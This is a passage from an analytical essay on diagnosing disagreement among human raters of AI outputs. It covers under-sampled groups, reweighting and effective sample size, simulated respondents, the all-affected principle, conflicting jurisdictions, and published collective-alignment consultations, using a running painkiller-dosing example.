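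A developer that finds a law indefensible can disobey it and accept the penalty, leave the country, or comply openly. Google complied openly in China from 2006 by telling users when it had removed search results, then moved its search service to Hong Kong in 2010. Leaving avoids taking part in censorship, but it may also deprive people of useful information on topics the law doesn't censor. Open compliance is easiest to defend when the missing material is limited and users can find it elsewhere. It is very hard to defend when the law requires a chatbot to state a falsehood, because telling users that the government required it would probably be illegal too.

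### Separate counts and shared effects

Once a developer has found that a disagreement comes from different valid rules, it should leave the question to the body with legal authority in each place. Recruiting more raters from A doesn't give A authority over patients in B, and pooling the votes would make the result depend on where the developer happened to recruit. The painkiller answer would win with seventy raters from A and thirty from B but lose if those numbers were reversed, even though no one had changed their mind and neither country had changed its law.

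The raters' views still matter within each country. The legislature in B may want to know that most patients there dislike its dosing law, and the developer can pass that on. Ratings can also guide the developer on points the law leaves open, such as how a chatbot should explain why it has left out a figure. For those points, it makes sense to count opinions in B separately from those in A.

Separate rules work less well when an output's effects cross borders. If country A allows chatbots to write malicious software and nine-tenths of the victims live elsewhere, A's voters get any benefit from the rule while other people bear most of the harm. Those people have standing too, and neither A's law nor a majority of A's raters can take that away. The affected countries need a common rule, which they could negotiate through a treaty or a joint regulator. A common rule may be unnecessary for material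 such as the Holocaust-denial post, because blocking access in Germany may keep most of the effect within places that allow it.

Until the countries agree on a common rule, the developer has to choose one. The strictest rule is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe and hard to contain, and when legitimate users lose little from a refusal. OpenAI's ban on helping anyone build biological weapons applies in every country, and it should, because a disease released in a permissive country could spread to all the others.

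## People who were never asked

Suppose the twenty-five people who would reject the painkiller answer all work night shifts, and the developer recruits raters through a platform that posts its tasks during the day. Only the seventy-five supporters see the question, and they all say yes. Their inter-rater agreement is perfect, and it would stay perfect if the developer repeated the question, clarified the rule or shared evidence about overdoses, because the raters include no objectors whose answers could change.

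The other causes of disagreement usually produce split ratings. When some people are missing from the pool of raters, their disagreement can go unseen, so unanimous ratings are not evidence that the public agrees. People can be missing for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Who is missing | Painkiller example | What can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An under-sampled group | Ten of the hundred raters live in the countryside, where 40 per cent of the population lives | Reweighting, or more raters from that group |
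| An absent group | The task is only in English, so nobody who speaks only Spanish takes part | Recruiting in Spanish |
| People who declined | Overdose survivors see the topic in the invitation and ignore it | Following up a random few of them |
| Those who cannot answer | Toddlers whose parents ask the chatbot about doses | Proxies who speak for their interests |

To find people who were never asked, a developer has to look beyond the ratings, compare the raters with an outside record such as a census or the chatbot's user statistics, and ask who would bear the consequences of each verdict. It should also check whom its recruitment screens out. Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for choices in designing, testing or aligning AI that exclude relevant disagreement or weaken its effect. One example is choosing raters for their record of agreeing with others, a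 practice noted by Munir and colleagues.

### Reweighting the painkiller vote

Suppose ninety of the hundred raters belong to group A, who live in cities, and ten belong to group B, who live in the countryside far from a hospital. Group A accepts the painkiller answer 75 per cent of the time and group B 25 per cent, so the expected count is 67.5 + 2.5 = 70 acceptances. If the population is 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B, its real support is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 25 = 55 per cent.

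The standard correction weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Raters in group A get 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and raters in group B get 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. The weighted vote is 55 per cent.

Unequal weights make the result less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights here add up to 100 and their squares to 200, so the effective sample size is 100² / 200 = 50. The developer paid a hundred people for a result about as precise as one from fifty people chosen at random.

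The uncertainty in the weighted vote comes from the uncertainty within each group. Its standard error is

√(0.6² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 90 + 0.4² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 10) = 0.061,

which gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 43 to 67 per cent. (Kish's figure of fifty people would give a slightly wider one, 41 to 69, because it ignores the fact that opinion varies less within each group than across the population.) The developer can no longer say that a majority accepts the answer. Without the weights, the same data would have given an interval of 61 to 79 per cent, which looks decisive and doesn't contain the true figure.

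The ten raters from group B account for four-fifths of the variance in the estimate, and if one of them changes sides, the result moves by 4 percentage points. Thirty more raters from group A would therefore leave the interval almost unchanged, while thirty more from group B would narrow it to about 47 to 63 per cent. Showing that the estimate of 55 per cent reflects a majority in the population would take about 290 raters recruited in proportion to that population.

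### Copying the ratings of an under-sampled group

Developers can apply the same correction when they train a model. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) multiply the weights by a constant, round them to whole numbers and include each rating that many times. In the painkiller example, multiplying by 1.5 turns the weights into 1 and 6. The 90 ratings from group A then appear once each and the 10 from group B appear six times each, which gives 90 and 60 ratings, the right 60/40 balance.

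They tested the method on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters. Half of the simulated population was lenient, meaning less likely than average to find a tweet offensive, and half was strict, meaning more likely by the same amount, which ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. A balanced dataset had six ratings from each type per tweet. An unbalanced one had six lenient ratings and three strict ones, and an adjusted version of it included each strict rating twice. The further apart the two types were, the less accurately a classifier trained on the unbalanced data estimated how many people would be offended. Training on the adjusted data fixed this almost completely.

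The classifiers' yes-or-no verdicts were about equally accurate whichever dataset they were trained on. A fall from 70 to 55 per cent doesn't change a majority verdict either, so a developer who checks only the verdicts could easily miss the problem. The method didn't improve the classifiers' estimates for hate speech, perhaps because few tweets received that label, although it seemed to help with the tweets that divided raters most. In the simulation, raters differed systematically only by type, and Eckman and colleagues knew each rater's type. A real developer has to guess which characteristics matter, as it does when choosing groups for NUTMEG.

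Copies also add no information. Software that treated the 150 ratings as 150 people would report an interval of 47 to 63 per cent, as if the developer had recruited thirty more people from group B.

### When weighting cannot help

If no raters come from group B, its weight would be 0.4 / 0, which is undefined, and there would be no answers to weight. The developer knows only that 75 per cent of group A accepts the painkiller answer. Support in the whole population could be anywhere from 45 per cent, if everyone in group B rejects the answer, to 85 per cent, if everyone in group B accepts it. More raters from group A wouldn't narrow that range much.

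People who decline cause a less visible problem. Suppose the developer invites 200 people, split evenly between supporters and objectors. Seventy per cent of the supporters reply but only 30 per cent of the objectors do, perhaps because many objectors want nothing to do with medical chatbots. Supporters then send 70 of the 100 replies. If the same thing happens in every age group, region and sex, the sample can match the census on all three and still overstate support by 20 points.

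The developer can investigate by taking a small random sample of the people who declined and trying hard to reach them, with a phone call, a higher fee or a shorter form. If fifteen of twenty turn out to object, the original count is badly biased. Some people will refuse again, and the developer should report how many.

### Evidence that the choice of raters matters

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 opinion-poll questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and the groups whose views the models reflected poorly included people over 65. The models are now obsolete, and the study doesn't show that raters caused the mismatch, because models also absorb opinions from their training text.

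In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what difference the choice of raters makes. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. Using the American and British participants, the researchers simulated what would happen if a small sample chose one model for everyone. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the American data, all-male samples tended to leave other people worse off. Samples of a hundred white people did better for the population on average than representative samples of the same size, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white.

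Even the most popular model was the favourite of only 45 per cent of the American participants who saw it, usually alongside three others. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, so preferences probably vary more in the wider population.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained models on different people's feedback. They collected 27,375 ratings of answers on gender-related subjects from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. (These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale.)

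The researchers then trained seven small models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberals or White participants scored higher for emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservatives or Black participants. The differences were 3 to 5 percentage points. The choice of raters changed the models' behaviour, but the results don't show whose feedback was better, because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring.

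How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority voting. That gap is more than twice the one between women's and men's feedback. Some of the advantage may come from more training data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers to label.

### Missing answers

A perfect sample of people can still give misleading ratings if the answers they choose from don't include what some of them want. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may hope for religious comfort, but the developer won't learn this by asking them to choose among four secular replies.

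*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measured this problem in a separate survey of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from five countries. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, and the researchers had selected most of the replies to express contrasting values. In every country, some people preferred secular replies and others traditional ones, and some favoured personal freedom while others favoured security. When answering in English, the 21 models tested almost always gave secular and individualist replies, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

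When a model generated four replies independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional one. Asking it to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. The researchers used that approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. HH, an older dataset, contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people.

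### Choosing a panel from volunteers

For decisions that need discussion, a developer can borrow methods from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents deliberate about a public policy. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that organisers usually invite thousands of people and draw a panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as college graduates, volunteer more readily, so organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population.

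Quotas conflict with giving every volunteer the same chance. Suppose 180 people from group A and 20 from group B volunteer for a panel of 50. A panel that matches the population needs 30 from A and 20 from B, so everyone in group B has to be picked, while each person in group A has a one-in-six chance.

Real assemblies have quotas on several characteristics at once, and an older selection method almost never chose volunteers with certain combinations of them. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal lottery would have given each a 6.4 per cent chance. Under the older method, at least one person's chance was no more than 0.03 per cent. Flanigan and colleagues' method instead picks a whole panel by lottery from panels that meet the quotas. It sets each panel's odds to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In the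 same assembly, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6 per cent.

A fairer lottery can't include people who ignored the invitation. Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, partly addressed this by matching its 108 members to the population on attitudes to climate change as well as age, education and other characteristics, according to *Creating pathways to just and sustainable food systems with citizen assemblies*. A developer could do the same with attitudes to medical chatbots, but it would first need a good estimate of those attitudes from another survey, which some people will also have ignored.

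### Who should have been asked

Weights have to match some population, and statistics can't determine which. If the painkiller rule is a matter for the whole country, support is 55 per cent. If only the chatbot's users count, and 80 per cent of them belong to group A, support is 65 per cent. If the developer counts people worldwide, and only 45 per cent of them live in cities, as group A does, support is 47.5 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

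Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name that *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) traces to a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan. A vote can't settle it because someone must first decide who may vote, as in Baum's example of women's suffrage.

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version, which would give a vote, through representatives, to everyone in the world whom a decision might possibly affect. The word "possibly" matters because who is actually affected depends on what the voters choose. For example, the vote may decide whether the developer launches its chatbot abroad, and therefore whether patients there are affected.

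In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that it once made sense to let people who lived near each other govern themselves together, because neighbours affected each other most often, most deeply and most predictably. Now that people and governments routinely affect others far away, he thinks those others should get a vote too, perhaps only on certain subjects.

The obvious objection to this principle is that it would give too many people a say. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought the principle was probably the best available, recalled a Latin American friend who suggested half-seriously that his people should vote in US elections. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, adds that a rejected suitor should have no vote on whom someone marries, even though the choice affects him deeply, and that job applicants should have no vote on whom a university hires. Valentini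 concludes that no general principle solves the boundary problem, because who should decide depends on the purpose of each practice and on the circumstances.

Defenders can reply that the principle applies only to matters open to collective decision. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that in an ideal world anyone could vote, but there would still be limits on what they could vote about. A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to those whom a decision binds. For a chatbot, that could include users but leave out a stranger who loses money to a scam email the chatbot wrote, which seems a serious omission.

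A developer can use the all-affected principle without giving everyone affected a vote. In a modest version that Fung and Gray describe, someone should investigate if a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it. They add that influence can take weaker forms than a vote, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects. Under this version, a developer whose raters include no overdose survivors or people in severe pain has good reason to look for some, whatever weight it later gives to their interests. It has no such reason to look for shareholders whose dividends might fall slightly, because their interest in the decision is too small.

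### Speaking for those who cannot answer

Toddlers can't rate a chatbot, but the painkiller rule affects them when a parent asks how much to give. The developer can use proxies, as Baum suggests, and should ask parents which answer would keep the child safest instead of which one they like. Parents also have their own interests, such as getting some sleep, so it helps to ask children's doctors and poison-centre staff as well.

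A developer can sometimes test how accurately proxies report other people's views. It could ask fourteen-year-olds for their views, separately ask their parents to predict those views, and count the mistakes. If parents are often wrong about teenagers, who can speak for themselves, the developer should be cautious about relying on parents to speak for younger children.

Nobody can run that test for animals or future people. Proxies can be fairly confident that a dog wants to avoid pain or that people in 2100 will need safe medicine, but they can't know how people in 2100 will weigh a stranger's freedom against the risk of an overdose. A developer should therefore rely on proxies mainly for basic interests, and report the proxies' answers separately from those of people who spoke for themselves.

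### Simulated respondents

A cheaper option is to ask a language model how the people left out would answer. Researchers call these simulated answers silicon samples, and recent work shows fairly clearly how far to trust them.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth twenty respondents if its predictions are, on average, as accurate as a poll of twenty people chosen at random. Sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys. On 250 questions from polls in October and early November 2026, which the models could not have seen in training, they were worth between 7 and 49. A poll of 23 people on a question that divides the public 55/45 typically misses by about 10 percentage points.

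Asking several models barely helps, because they make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen combined were as informative as 25 respondents. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. Agreement between models is therefore no better evidence of public agreement than agreement between raters who all live in cities.

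The models are also weakest where a developer would need them most. The best one was only as useful as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys with many people who are under-represented online, such as those in Africa and Latin America. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulations were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that simulated national averages in a European survey had almost no correlation with real ones until the model received the country's name, and even then the correlation was only 0.52.

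Accurate totals can also hide unrealistic individuals. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared real and simulated people's complete sets of answers to a hundred survey questions. It measured how far real people were from the most similar simulated person, where a score of 1 means as close as another sample of real people would be. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. In the main tests, they did worse than a program that drew each answer separately at random from the real totals. Stronger models and other settings sometimes narrowed the gap, but none did as well as a statistical model fitted to real answers. Someone who objects to the painkiller answer may hold an unusual combination of views, which such simulations tend to miss.

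Models are much more useful when they have real answers to work from. When Bang and colleagues gave the best model a poll's overall result and asked it to estimate the answers of American subgroups, its estimates became as informative as the answers of 163 respondents, up from 27. But a developer that has missed group B doesn't have an accurate overall result to supply. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes models that predicted individuals' survey answers about 85 per cent as well as those people's own earlier answers did, but these models had already read two-hour interviews with the same people.

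If a model's prediction were as informative as answers from fifteen people in group B, the developer could combine it with the ten real answers and narrow the interval for the painkiller vote from 43–67 per cent to about 46–64, which still wouldn't establish a majority. Fifteen is also an average over many questions. The model could be badly wrong about this one, and without any raters from group B, the developer couldn't tell whether it was. Simulations are better suited to drafting questions and guessing which groups might object, so the developer knows whom to recruit first.

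### Recruit, or narrow the claim

A developer that discovers that a group is missing from its raters should stop treating the raters' answers as the public's opinion. It can pause the decision and recruit people from that group, or limit its claim to the people it asked. To limit the claim honestly, it would report that seventy of the hundred raters accepted the painkiller answer and that ninety of the hundred lived in cities.

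Recruitment is most urgent when the missing group could change the result. If 75 per cent of the people a developer can reach accept an answer, an absent group whose members all object would have to make up more than a third of the population to overturn the majority. A smaller group can still be a reason to wait if its members would suffer most of the harm, because their claim to a hearing doesn't depend on whether they could change the result.

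In the meantime, the developer can give the chatbot a temporary rule, preferably one that would do little damage if it proved wrong, and set a date to review it. For the painkiller question, the chatbot might state the dose with an overdose warning until more people from group B have answered. They should also have a chance to explain their answers, because the developer might miss something important if it only multiplied ten ratings by four. If they say that the nearest hospital is two hours away, for example, the developer can consider adding advice about what to do while waiting for an ambulance.

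## Putting the diagnoses in order and deciding who makes them

A developer rarely knows in advance what caused a split vote, so it has to run several tests. A sensible order is to check whom it asked, repeat the question, clarify the task and the rule, share evidence, sort the remaining answers by jurisdiction, and then treat any remaining disagreement as moral.

Checking the sample comes first because anyone recruited later has to start the other steps from the beginning. Repeating the question has to come before clarifying it because once the wording changes, people are answering a new question, and the developer can't tell how many would have changed their answers anyway. Clarification comes before evidence because someone who thinks the question covers children will read overdose figures differently from someone who knows it is limited to healthy adults. Clarification alone can also settle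 many disagreements. OpenAI reports that its staff often reached real consensus on the Model Spec once they had written down the trade-offs precisely.

Sorting by jurisdiction comes after the check for misreading, even though looking up a law is quick. A rater who lives under a strict law may have rejected the answer because they misread a line, and sorting by jurisdiction first would hide that. Moral disagreement comes last because a developer can identify it only by ruling out the other causes. Anything the earlier tests miss will therefore be counted as moral disagreement too.

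| Cause | Test | Telling result | Remedy | Whose judgment counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing representation | Compare the raters with the people the rule affects | A group has far fewer raters than its share of those people | Recruit, or narrow the claim | Everyone with standing, including those still to be asked |
| Noise | Repeat the question after a gap | People switch in both directions | Combine several answers from each person | The same people, counted equally |
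| Error | Point out the instruction or fact, and let raters review their reasons | The rater withdraws the answer | Count the corrected answer | The rater, or someone with a better record on checkable questions |
| Unclear rule | Ask again under each possible wording | Verdicts follow the wording | Rewrite the rule and hold a new vote | Whoever has authority over the rule |
| Factual disagreement | Ask for estimates, share evidence and ask again | Verdicts change along with estimates | Use the best available estimate | People who have predicted similar things well |
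| Conflicting jurisdictions | Ask about the same answer in each place | Verdicts change with the place | Keep separate rules, unless the effects cross borders | The body with authority in each place |
| Moral disagreement | Run all the tests above | The objection survives them | Use a fair procedure | Everyone with standing, however poor their forecasts |

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the law first, but they are writing about how an AI system should handle a live request. They want it to watch for three signals: conflicting objectives, disagreement among legitimate stakeholders, and missing information that makes an immediate answer irresponsible. In their example, a hospital's compliance lead wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected leak of a contractor's spreadsheet. The system should apply privacy and other legal limits, then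 ask whether the person is authorised and what has happened, then consider the positions of patients, the board and the contractor. It should write the briefing only after these steps, and leave out personal data.

A system that puts off checking the law might disclose a patient's details first. A developer sorting old ratings doesn't run that risk, but its chatbot must still obey the law in the meantime.

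Bao and colleagues tried 91 invented prompts of this kind on four models. Of the 364 responses, 13.7 per cent handled the problem properly, or 27.2 per cent counting partial successes. The researchers present this as a demonstration, not an estimate of how often models fail. They suggest treating low agreement between groups as a sign of stakeholder disagreement, but different laws or different readings of a rule would also produce low agreement. A developer would still need the other tests to find the cause.

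### The painkiller vote from start to finish

Suppose 96 of the hundred raters live in country A and four live in country B, which has the dosing law described earlier. In the first check, the developer finds that rural people make up 30 per cent of the chatbot's users in A but only 8 of the 96 raters there. It starts recruiting more rural raters and meanwhile tests the answers it already has.

| Step | What happens | Accept | Reject |
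| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First vote | | 70 | 30 |
| Repeat the question | Five people switch in each direction | 70 | 30 |
| Clarify the task and the rule | Eight people move from reject to accept | 78 | 22 |
| Share evidence | Six more people move from reject to accept | 84 | 16 |
| Sort by jurisdiction | Four objectors are applying the law of country B | 84 | 12 |

Repeating the vote doesn't change the count, but ten people switch sides. With the correction for random flips described earlier, the stable split would be about 72 to 28, so noise explains little of the disagreement. Noise still affects whom the developer should talk to, because five of the thirty people who objected in the first vote would have accepted the answer if asked again.

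The eight and six in the table are what remains after subtracting random switching, which the developer can estimate by showing some raters the old wording again. Real clarifications and evidence would probably also turn some supporters into objectors.

After these steps, 84 of the 96 people in A (87.5 per cent) accept the answer, and the other 12 object on what appear to be moral grounds. The first vote made moral opposition look more than twice as large.

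### Eight raters for 30 per cent of users

Six of the twelve objectors are among the eight rural raters. Support is therefore 2 out of 8 among rural raters and 82 out of 88 among the others. Weighting the two groups by their share of users gives

0.7 × 82/88 + 0.3 × 2/8 = 0.727,

or about 73 per cent, nearly 15 points lower than the unweighted figure.

Weighting corrects the imbalance, but each rural rater now moves the weighted figure by almost 4 points, compared with less than 1 point for anyone else. If two out of eight people accept an answer, true support in their group could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. That uncertainty alone means total support could be anywhere from 66 to 85 per cent.

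Even if every rural user rejected the answer, about 65 per cent of all users would still accept it. The developer still needs more rural raters, because it can't tell whether most rural users are for the rule or against it. If most are against it, other people are choosing a rule for a group that doesn't want it. If eighty rural users rated the answer and twenty accepted it, the plausible range for rural support would narrow to about 16 to 36 per cent. The developer could also ask sixty objectors for their reasons instead of six. The new raters would have to go through the same steps as everyone else, because some will have misread the question too.

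### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Fourteen objectors changed their minds after a clarification or new evidence. A developer might conclude that the remaining twelve are also mistaken but more stubborn, and delete their answers. Support in country A would then be 84 out of 84. Six of the eight rural raters would disappear from the data, and nobody looking at the data later would know that anyone had a moral objection.

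The opposite mistake is to treat an error as a moral view. If the developer assumes that the eight people who misunderstood the question object to the rule on moral grounds, it may weaken the rule to satisfy a concern they don't have. The mistake can also be dangerous. If some raters wrongly believe that twice the printed dose is safe, a developer that calls this a difference in values might have the chatbot present their belief as one reasonable opinion among several.

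A developer that mistakes noise for moral disagreement may build two versions of a chatbot for two camps that don't exist. If it mistakes a legal difference for a moral one, it will let voters in one jurisdiction overrule the legislature in another.

Suppose wrongly discarding a moral objection is k times as bad as wrongly protecting a mistake, and a particular objection has probability q of being moral. The expected loss is kq from discarding it and 1 − q from protecting it, so the developer should protect it whenever q is above 1/(1 + k). If k is 4, the developer should protect any objection with more than a 20 per cent chance of being moral. For most policy questions k should be fairly high, because a protected mistake stays on record and someone can correct it later, while a deleted objection is lost. For a checkable claim about a lethal dose, k should be very low.

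Published studies that sort disagreements by cause suggest that mistakes often account for only a minority of them. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether a note written to add context to one social media post also applied to another, and they disagreed about 48 of 186 pairs. Reading or attention errors caused 27 per cent of these disagreements, and 29 per cent were about whether the post made a factual claim or only expressed an opinion. The remaining 44 per cent came from ambiguity or from other differences in interpretation and background knowledge. This last group combines unclear wording with differences in what people knew, which call for different remedies.

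### Who gets to diagnose

The developer usually decides what counts as a mistake, and it has an interest in the result. If it treats dissent as noise, it gets a larger majority and has fewer objections to answer before releasing a product. Researchers without a product feel a similar pressure. Most of the annotation managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement, often because they thought outsiders would not otherwise accept their data as valid. Several believed some items were ambiguous, but they still needed one label per item for the next stage of work.

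Raters are in a weak position to challenge a diagnosis. Harvey and colleagues describe an industry that sends much of its labelling to low-paid workers in poorer countries. A worker who may lose pay for disagreeing has good reason to give the answer they expect from the majority.

A developer can also gain by calling a factual dispute a moral one. If evidence shows that a profitable feature harms users, the developer may prefer to say that reasonable people have different values and leave the choice to each user.

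Four safeguards would make this kind of self-serving diagnosis harder:

- **Tests fixed in advance.** Before the first vote, the developer writes down how often it will repeat the question, what evidence it will share and which results would support each diagnosis. Otherwise it can keep presenting evidence until enough objectors give in. It should also test supporters in the same way, because a developer that questions only objectors can only ever increase support.
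- **Published disaggregated data.** Outsiders can redo the sorting if they can see each person's answer at each step, the person's reasons and the developer's diagnosis. Eight rural raters might be easy to identify, so the public version may have to omit some details that an auditor can see.
- **Appeal.** The developer tells raters when it has classified their answers as mistakes, and someone who wasn't involved in the original decision hears any challenge. Affected people who were not raters need a way to object too.
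- **Outside audit.** An auditor diagnoses a random sample of the answers without seeing the developer's labels, and includes plenty of the answers that the developer discarded.

Medical research and financial reporting use similar safeguards. These safeguards can't make a diagnosis correct. An auditor who relies on the developer for future work may also be as reluctant to find fault as the developer's own staff.

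### When people dispute the diagnosis

An objector may say an answer expresses a moral conviction while the developer says it is a misreading. People with no stake in the dispute can also disagree about this. The researchers who sorted disagreements for *Diverging Preferences* often chose different categories for the same disagreement, even though they had helped design the categories.

Diagnosing an answer is a kind of rating, so the same tests apply. Two people can sort the same objections independently, sort them again a few weeks later, and clarify any category they understand differently. They could still disagree about why they disagree, and so on indefinitely, so the developer needs a default for cases that remain disputed. A reasonable default is to accept a rater's own explanation unless a test contradicts it, as when a rater claims a moral objection but accepts the answer after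 noticing the line about healthy adults.

Each side's opinion of the other can also help with the diagnosis. When annotators for *ToxiREX* marked a disagreement as subjective, they usually kept their own interpretation but recognised that the other person had understood the comment and the labelling scheme. If supporters and objectors in the painkiller vote say the same about each other, the developer has little reason to call either side careless.

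Some disputes about a diagnosis don't need to be settled, because the decision would be the same either way. Suppose the six people who changed their votes after seeing evidence were really moral objectors who gave in out of politeness. Support in country A would then be 78 out of 96, or 81 per cent, so a developer that needs only a simple majority could leave the matter open. But a developer that had promised to add an overdose warning if more than 15 per cent of people objected morally would have to settle it, because moral objectors would make up 18.75 per cent if the six were included and 12.5 per cent if they weren't.

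### What real consultations separated

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. A language model also ranked the answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were often about politics, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

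OpenAI sorted the resulting proposals into clarifications, where people wanted what OpenAI already intended but the Spec's wording was unclear, and changes of principle, where the disagreement was deeper. The participants had no part in the sorting. Researchers and a language model worked from the participants' rankings and comments, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The published method doesn't include repeating questions or sorting answers by jurisdiction. All participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI left disagreements among them for later research.

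LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the consultation led OpenAI to revise its guidance on political content. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and set some aside after an internal review. It was cautious partly because participants had judged single examples without considering wider risks, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. Following the procedure above would mean giving participants any relevant facts they lacked and asking them again, but OpenAI concluded that larger changes needed more deliberation and expert input.

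In some earlier pilot studies, participants reviewed proposed rules as well as examples. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), these studies led to some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 consultation, came closer to finding out why people disagreed. It published the criteria that participants had used to judge answers. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Language models then removed criteria that they classified as unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side". The cleaning process didn't include asking the participant who wrote that request whether they had been careless or torn between two aims.

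The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects dominant views. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request to avoid religious commentary and another to explain the Islamic context, but the shorter version includes neither.

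Their accuracy test might not reveal such losses. The short version correctly predicted which of two new answers participants ranked higher overall in 76 per cent of pairs, and the full version did so in 75 per cent. Because the overall ranking is an average, criteria that leave out a minority's reasons can predict it as well as criteria that include them. Averaging the ratings of each criterion also hides even splits, as anonymous votes do, because a criterion that half the raters give 10 and half give −10 averages zero. CoVal reports no changes to the Model Spec.

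In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained an experimental model on principles drawn from the statements of about 1,000 Americans whom Anthropic consulted in 2023. They found that it was less biased than a comparison model across nine social dimensions and did equally well at language and mathematics. They also found that on contentious topics it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

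The project favoured statements that both of its main opinion groups supported, and measured this by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. By that measure, the painkiller rule would score about 0.93 × 0.25 = 0.23 if the two groups were rural users and everyone else. The votes didn't record why people disagreed, so a misread word could lower a statement's score as much as a moral objection could. The researchers who led the project turned the public's statements into principles. Caputo points out that the chosen principles governed the model even when the user disagreed with them.

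Another experiment gave participants more influence over whose experience mattered. *What are human values* (2024) describes a trial in which 500 Americans considered three divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice, and voted on which values were wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts. 89 per cent of participants thought the result was fair, even if their own value had not been voted wisest. However, they were judging the process and had not yet used a chatbot that followed the result.

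*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system designed to reduce disagreement rather than diagnose it. A language model uses the opinions of a small group to draft statements that all the members might support. The members rank the drafts and criticise the winner, which the model then revises. In experiments in the United Kingdom, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups became less divided. This may be because some people changed their values or learned something from the others, or because some accepted a vague sentence that each side read differently. The system doesn't check facts, so it can also help a group agree on something false. The experiments concerned British public policy and did not change any rules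 for AI.

Consultations can also miss people for technical reasons. In an update on its grants for public consultation projects, OpenAI reported that speech-recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, so a team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing group discussions. OpenAI also reported that compromise could be difficult when a small group had strong opinions.

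### Different rules for different questions

Once a developer has separated the causes of disagreement, it doesn't have to use the same aggregation method for everything. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) consider groups that must answer several connected questions, and suggest that different questions may call for different methods. For example, a panel of economists might average its estimates of productivity and employment but vote on which equation connects them to national income.

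The painkiller question also has connected parts. The table repeats the estimates of raters A, B and C from the section on facts and values. As in that section, a rater accepts the answer if the chance of harm multiplied by its weight is below 1.

| | Chance of harm | Weight of the harm | Chance × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
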